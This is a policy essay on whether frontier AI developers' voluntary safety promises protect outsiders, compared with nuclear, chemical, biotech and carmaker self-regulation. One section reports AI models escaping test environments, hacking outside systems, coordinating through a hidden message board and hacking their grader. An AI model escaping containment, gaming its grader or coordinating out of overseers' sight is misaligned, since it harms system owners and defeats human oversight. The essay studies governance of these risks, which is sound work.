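Loss of control over an AI system is the clearest case of a harm that would affect members as well as outsiders. A system that pursues its own goals may well damage the company running it before it harms anyone else. Developers are therefore likely to be most willing to agree on norms about containing their systems, testing whether they follow instructions, and warning each other of failures. These norms are likely to hold best when the danger looks high and companies can see what their rivals are doing. They are likely to weaken when members think the risk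 is small, even if it is well above what outsiders would accept.

Some catastrophes fall outside this category. If a terrorist used a model to start an epidemic that killed millions of people in distant countries, the developer might lose no staff and still be in business the next year, so it would fear the reaction rather than the epidemic itself.

A company whose product causes harm can lose customers, damage its reputation or face new regulation. Other AI companies may suffer too, as nuclear operators do because they share a reputation, so they have a reason to punish a careless member. The theory predicts norms against harms that the public can see and trace to an AI product, with members' effort depending more on how much publicity a harm gets than on how severe it is. It also predicts that members will tend to keep quiet about accidents when that costs less than preventing them, since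 either can protect the group's reputation.

Even when harms affect the market directly, a company may do too little to prevent them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest less in safety than would maximize either the industry's profit or the welfare of everyone in the market, because it does not receive the full value of its investment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, even when the timing that maximizes their joint profit would also suit society. In such cases, a norm that helped members would also help outsiders.

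Some harms fall only on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people depicted without their consent in AI-generated sexual images. It says companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues add defendants whom a biased risk-assessment tool treats unfairly, workers who lose their jobs to automation, and future generations, who cannot penalize anyone. For harms like these, pM is close to zero even when pL is large. The theory predicts either no norm or one that places almost no burden on members, unless their own consciences or their employees push them further.

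The one exception is when R is larger than B. Members will then gladly adopt a norm against a harm that never touches them, because they profit from the restriction. Outsiders might get real protection from a rule that members adopted mainly because it raises prices. The rule might equally target a harm that was never likely, and the companies would describe it as a safety measure in both cases.

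## The restraint that frontier developers have agreed to so far

Frontier developers have made many promises about safety since 2023. Whom a promise serves depends on what it restrains, whom it burdens, whom it protects, who checks that companies keep it, and what happens to a company that breaks it. These details are a better guide than the promise's wording. Developers have usually specified the dangers but not the penalties for breaking their promises.

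### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and spreads good practice. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats they discover. Members give up little by doing this, and each gains from hearing about flaws that its own models may have. Outsiders gain as well, but the Forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

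Companies promise more restraint in their safety frameworks. A developer names dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it must have ready before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below a set threshold. These promises would mainly have benefited outsiders. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them, and the commitments included no penalty for a company that broke its promises.

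Most of the largest developers published a framework in time. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word, but Google disagreed and the dispute went no further.

The companies also loosened the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy, which was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

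The threshold model predicts both changes from a company acting alone, and the public may lose little from them if rivals release the same capability anyway. But under a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone.

### Offers and warnings in mid-2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models. Developers could give national security agencies early access to the systems that were best at hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

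Anthropic made a conditional offer to pause in the same month. The condition is a sensible answer to the problem of acting alone, but the offer restrains nobody until the condition is met, and Anthropic gives up nothing in the meantime. In November, Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

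In July, employees of the frontier developers published a statement about competitive pressure, asking for preparations to "pace the frontier" in case slowing down became necessary. Amodei later used the phrase himself. The statement did not bind any employer, but it somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that staff want more caution than founders.

Meanwhile, the heads of the three best-known developers were publishing plans for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role. In early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and other leading companies to a meeting about how it would treat frontier models. The companies at the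 meeting had the most influence over these rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the result was secret.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI found out only after the attack that for months it had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board.

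Amodei adds that some of the agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and that they tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he was alarmed by what more capable agents might do.

The incident was one of several. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story broke during a speech by Altman.

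These incidents exposed two gaps in the earlier promises. The harm happened while developers were training and testing models, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. A norm also depends on members seeing what the others do, but OpenAI had not seen what was happening inside its own training runs, so its rivals could hardly have noticed and punished it sooner.

The rivals did not try very hard to punish it later either. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. This is an admirable way to learn from an accident, but it is quite unlike Shasta County, where neighbours would have spread the word about the rancher whose cattle got loose.

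### Four companies endorse a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, so he now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He also believes time is short because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer. He attributes this mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

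His plan has three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to its staff and systems. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

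Only letting in evaluators could start small, in the way David Friedman described for whaling customs. A company that does this may win the trust of customers, staff and officials even if no other company does the same. A limit on the speed of development, like a limit on how many whales are caught, needs nearly everyone to take part.

Amodei also argues that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, because unrestrained Chinese projects would then pull ahead and create a serious security risk. The protection outsiders get from his second step would therefore depend on the size of that lead as well as the size of the danger. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how he ranks possible deals with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the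 easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

Rivals responded quickly. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". He also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. In the evening, Hassabis said that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

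None of the three had agreed to a particular pace, a date or a penalty. They also had reasons to speak up that had little to do with safety. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centers were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the endorsements could have helped the industry even if nobody slowed down. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government. He wrote that not doing so would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their own favour.

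Sacks opposed a slowdown, so he had an interest in the argument, but his test is fair for the parts of the plan that a company can carry out alone. Altman more or less accepted it when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The test is less fair for the common speed limit, because a company that refuses to slow down by itself may still sincerely want everyone to slow down together, as the models of racing show.

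OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also begun to cooperate directly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. This cooperation doesn't restrain any of them, but it helps them see what the others are doing, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### OpenAI stops twice

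The clearest acts of restraint in 2026 were two pauses by OpenAI. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

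OpenAI lost time and had idle staff during these pauses, but they protected people outside the company, including the owners of any system that an escaped model might have attacked. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, since another hacking scandal would have hurt it badly. The company itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

The pauses were short. Eleven days is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and the pause in training did not interrupt sales. On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI launched products at its annual developer event that were meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell its shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That may have relieved some pressure on the company, but it did not hold back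 any model, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text runs to a single page under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

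1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned with their developers' intentions, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
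3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements for now. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

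The accord improves on the earlier promises in at least one respect, because the companies agreed to monitor models during training, when the hacking incidents happened, as well as after release. But none of the four layers obliges a company to delay, limit or withhold anything. A restraint norm can consist of testing alone, and this one nearly does. It requires some auditors, some staff and some of the directors' time, which is very little for an industry in which a single company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In the threshold model, B is therefore tiny. Companies will readily agree to such a measure, and it is worth having even if it removes only a little risk, but it does not require them to slow down.

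The third layer is also weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A developer with lax controls that worked as designed could pass, while one that aimed higher and fell short could fail. The accord sets no common level of acceptable risk for auditors to measure developers against, although the companies' regular meetings might produce one.

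Enforcement has come mainly from the government. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Almost at once, it had to deal with a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The officials warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

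The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

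The accord had no deadlines until December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) adds that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed the deadlines.

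### The race to the top

Amodei has a theory, which he calls the "race to the top", of how good practice could spread even without penalties. A leading developer shows that a responsible practice is possible. It publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its risk analyses so that the public can watch the industry more closely. Other companies then copy the practice because they would otherwise lose out in the market. Amodei says Anthropic's founders created the company partly to start such a race.

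Hiring is Amodei's main example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it centrally, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

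In Ellickson's terms, this is informal enforcement through gossip, and the developer's punishment is losing a good engineer. It gives employees and customers some influence over developers, even though they don't help set the norms. But Amodei does not name any X or any company that adopted one, and "more interested" may mean anything from adopting a new policy to adding a paragraph to the recruitment page. He also has a stake in the theory, since it justifies running a company that builds the technology he warns about.

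The public record offers better evidence than his anecdote that practices spread from one developer to another. Two rivals published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. Altman promised embedded evaluators within days of Amodei, and outside assessment was part of the accord by the end of the month. But practices also get weaker as they spread. Amodei proposed evaluators with continuing access much like an employee's, while the six companies agreed to an "auditor or evaluator" without specifying its access. Developers also copy lower standards, as the companies showed when they loosened their frameworks with less careful rivals in mind.

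Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring mechanism but doubts the "race to the top" strategy. Amodei concedes that such a race works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. That would be a reasonable trade if the "top" were safe enough, but he thinks it is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can move others towards safer practice from second place, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

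Mowshowitz has a smaller worry about the evidence. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may therefore praise X whether or not it influenced them. Other companies then overestimate how much recruits care about X. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Amodei has said that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but he thinks that at other times it does not, and that it sometimes has less choice than it appears to.

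The most important argument here is the one about the "top", and it depends on how dangerous AI is. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small. On that view, spreading the most careful company's practices gives the public most of what it needs. But if the remaining danger is large even when everyone follows the best current practice, the race mainly produces better-run companies that reach the danger sooner.

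Amodei no longer relies on the race alone. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wants individual states to be free to go further in most areas, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He writes that it has taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to make them more formal over time.

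### Which harms the promises leave out

By early December 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its work twice, Anthropic had given evaluators access, and several companies had disclosed embarrassing incidents. Most of the rest had been promised but not yet done. The accord's first deadlines were weeks away, and the speed limit was still only a proposal by Amodei.

It is doubtful whether even the promises amount to norms, because the pressure in 2026 came from employees, journalists, politicians and a presidential task force rather than from other developers. Rivals praised each other's statements and mostly refrained from criticizing each other's accidents. This could change once auditors start to report, because companies will then see more easily when a competitor has cut corners. For now, the developers' restraint looks more like individual decisions made under public pressure than like the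 order whalers kept among themselves.

The harms covered are roughly those the theory predicts. The promises concentrate on models that escape their developers' control and hack other systems. Such incidents are dangerous for the companies, visible to the public and easy to trace. Biological and chemical threats are a partial exception, since all six companies agreed to monitor for them even though a developer might come through such a disaster unharmed. That may reflect concern for other people, fear of the reaction, or the interests of the government that took part in the talks.

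Developers have agreed to do much less about harms that fall only on outsiders. None of the accord's four layers deals with fake sexual images, biased risk assessments or lost jobs. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the main risks of AI, but none of his three steps addresses it. The accord does not even provide for the direct victims of the incidents that prompted it. A company that follows all four layers must fix its controls after a model breaks into somebody's computers, but it has not promised to tell the owner or to pay for the damage.

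In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a broader document, the Dumfries House Principles, which cover fairness, human dignity and the environment as well as human control of AI. The Ditchley Foundation drafted them after King Charles III invited the parties to Scotland. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the ten principles bind anyone. They reach far more outsiders than the accord does, but they have no auditor, deadline or committee.

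## What self-restraint did for outsiders in other industries

The frontier developers' promises are too new to show whether they protect anyone. Some older industries have restrained themselves for decades in response to a danger to the public, and a few offer evidence of what outsiders gained or lost.

### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the whole industry suffered. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research that found that electric utilities' shares fell in general. It also quotes the founding chairman of the industry's new safety body, who realized that an accident at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

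That body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that ran American reactors founded it in December 1979, two months after a presidential commission told them to set and police their own standards. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, later studied it as a possible model for oil drilling. Every two years, an INPO team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other nuclear companies, spends two weeks inspecting each plant. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, for example, and checks whether staff learn from mistakes.

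INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. The public never sees the grades, but INPO notifies the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if it finds serious problems at a plant.

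INPO's members were about as close-knit as Ellickson's whalers. Unlike the whalers, most were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a utility lost no customers by showing a neighbour how to run a reactor more safely.

Even so, INPO struggled with Philadelphia Electric, a member that would not listen. The company ran and partly owned Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a letter that Austin (1988) sent to the NRC on the company's behalf. INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". He met the company's two top executives privately in April 1986. Management remained defensive, and the plant stayed open.

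On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC had heard this from engineers the company had hired to improve the operators' conduct. The engineers had already complained to management, without success. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

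INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's recovery plan would not last. He also asked the company to send his letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and its insurer, which already required INPO's reports as a condition of cover. The chief executive and Austin left their posts in 1988. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but the grade of 5 in 1986 had not triggered one. INPO knew about the plant's decline for more than two years, but the plant stayed open until the regulator closed it.

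In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of INPO, Joseph Rees considers the organization a surprising success, and he may well be right. No American reactor has had an accident as bad as Three Mile Island since, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. But every company that ran a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Meltdowns are also so rare that a few decades without one prove little. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

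Coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, offers a rough comparison. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts how utilities opposed regulation of the ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO. It was therefore inspected closely for nuclear hazards but hardly at all for coal ash, which suggests that the inspectors and the regulator mattered more than any general sense of responsibility.

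### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies were already unpopular in the United States, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

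Members accepted ten principles and six codes that together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so during the 1990s.

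King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked without formal penalties. It plausibly could, since executives could shame each other at meetings, new values could spread, and careful companies could teach the others. But a careless company might also join to hide among better ones, or sign the codes and do nothing.

American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, so King and Lenox could track 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies until 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which companies had to report smaller spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

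Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members. Measured against similar plants, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, but that adjustment relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that members improved no faster than non-members.

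After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that activists and officials may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, membership protected companies from the pressure that made others clean up. Some of the gap may not be real, because members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start and so looked dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

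The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger doubted that these comparisons were fair, because companies chose whether to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, they looked for plants whose membership had little to do with their own circumstances. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey, and its plant in Louisiana would become a member too. An early draft found no benefit on average, and in some versions members' air pollution was 7–9% worse for a plant of a given size. In their final estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, about as much as the industry usually cuts in four years. The figure depends on the method, but none of these estimates shows that members' neighbours got cleaner air.

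The same two researchers reached a more favorable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, which would still save about $180 million a year.

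The larger estimate is hard to believe. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The 69% reduction rests on the assumption that members would otherwise have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* also show that the main results are significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. The smaller estimate is more plausible and would still be a real benefit.

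Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because of what each costs the company. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers want to avoid it for their own sake. Preventing one may take little more than closer attention from managers. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the company gets little in return if the pollutant is legal. In the threshold model, M is high and B is low for accidents, and the reverse is true for pollution.

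The accidents in this study also each killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and companies had to report them because they happened at work. Most of the people hurt were therefore probably employees rather than neighbours. This makes the two results less contradictory than they look, because the programme may have helped people whose injuries cost the companies money while doing nothing for people downwind.

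The companies themselves got what they wanted. Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which no longer alarmed investors as much about other companies. Barnett and King think this was because members had opened their plants to visitors and explained the risks in advance. Share prices move for many reasons, and the model accounts for only 1–2% of the variation, but the pattern is consistent.

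King and Lenox explain how members could gain so much without reducing pollution. The chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the problem. That wouldn't work for fishermen, because overfishing depletes the fish regardless of public opinion.

Responsible Care later added independent auditors, and from 2005 it required all members to use them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. These results are discouraging for the White House accord, which also relies on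 external auditors.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists once stopped work before anyone was known to have been hurt. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have defied it.

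In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Several lawyers had warned them that they could be liable if anyone fell ill, and this seems to have helped them agree.

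The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. A scientist who broke them could lose grants. This happened to Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 put altered cells into two patients abroad without approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

Most people at Asilomar were molecular biologists. Journalists attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians, who would have been among the first to fall ill, or people who lived near the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied the matter. After only a few months,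 the panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, so the subject was evidently not too technical for outsiders.

The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This made it easier to agree on laboratory safety, but the agreement did not cover the people most likely to cause harm on purpose. The Soviet Union, whose scientists attended the meeting, was then building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

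It is hard to tell how much the pause protected anyone. No epidemic followed, but later experiments suggested that the danger had been small, and the authorities began to relax the guidelines within a few years. Stopping was still sensible given what people knew in 1974. Scientists also gave up little, because the pause lasted about eight months, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and they had plenty of other experiments to do. They benefited as well, since Congress considered a series of bills to regulate the research in 1977 and passed none.

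### Carmakers that held back cleaner engines

Carmakers have twice been accused of holding back a remedy, whereas the biologists held back a danger. By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. The American carmakers announced that they would work on the problem together, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents for free. The arrangement looked admirable because no company would profit from cleaner air or keep a good invention to itself.

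In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting a device that captured engine fumes on cars sold outside California, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. In 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models.

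California could require exhaust controls without relying on the carmakers' claims, because state law made the controls mandatory once officials had approved at least two suitable devices. In June 1964 officials approved four, all made by companies outside the carmakers' group. The carmakers soon changed their position and concluded that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

The companies denied the charges and settled in the autumn of 1969 without paying a fine. They promised not to agree among themselves to delay pollution controls, and to license their existing patents to anyone for free. Because there was no trial, no court weighed the evidence or worked out how much extra smog people had breathed. The 1964 episode is still evidence for the charges, because the carmakers did within months what they had said would take longer.

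The European case is better documented, because the companies admitted it. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings. One topic was AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and on how far cars should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue cars would use. Each therefore knew that its rivals would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

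In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but it paid nothing because it had reported the others. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for holding back technology, with no price-fixing. It did not have to measure the effect on health and did not try to. All the companies had the technology to beat the legal emissions limits, so some people probably breathed dirtier air, but nobody knows how much dirtier.

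Both groups of carmakers met often, understood each other's technology and trusted each other to keep to what they had agreed, which are the things that make norms work. None of this helped outsiders, because the carmakers had agreed to do less for them.

### When outsiders gained

| Case | Shared reputation | Harm that outsiders could measure | State ready to act | Penalty for breaking ranks | Effect on outsiders |
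|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Strong | Partly, through inspections | Yes | Shame, backed by the regulator and insurer | Probably safer |
| Responsible Care | Strong | Yes, for emissions | Less so for legal pollution | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | No cleaner air, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Recombinant DNA | Strong | No | Yes, through research grants | None at first, then loss of grants | Unclear, because the danger was small |
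| American carmakers | Fairly strong | Smog, but not who delayed what | California, then Washington | None known | Probably dirtier air |
| German carmakers | Weaker | Not the missing improvement | Only years later | None known | Probably dirtier air |

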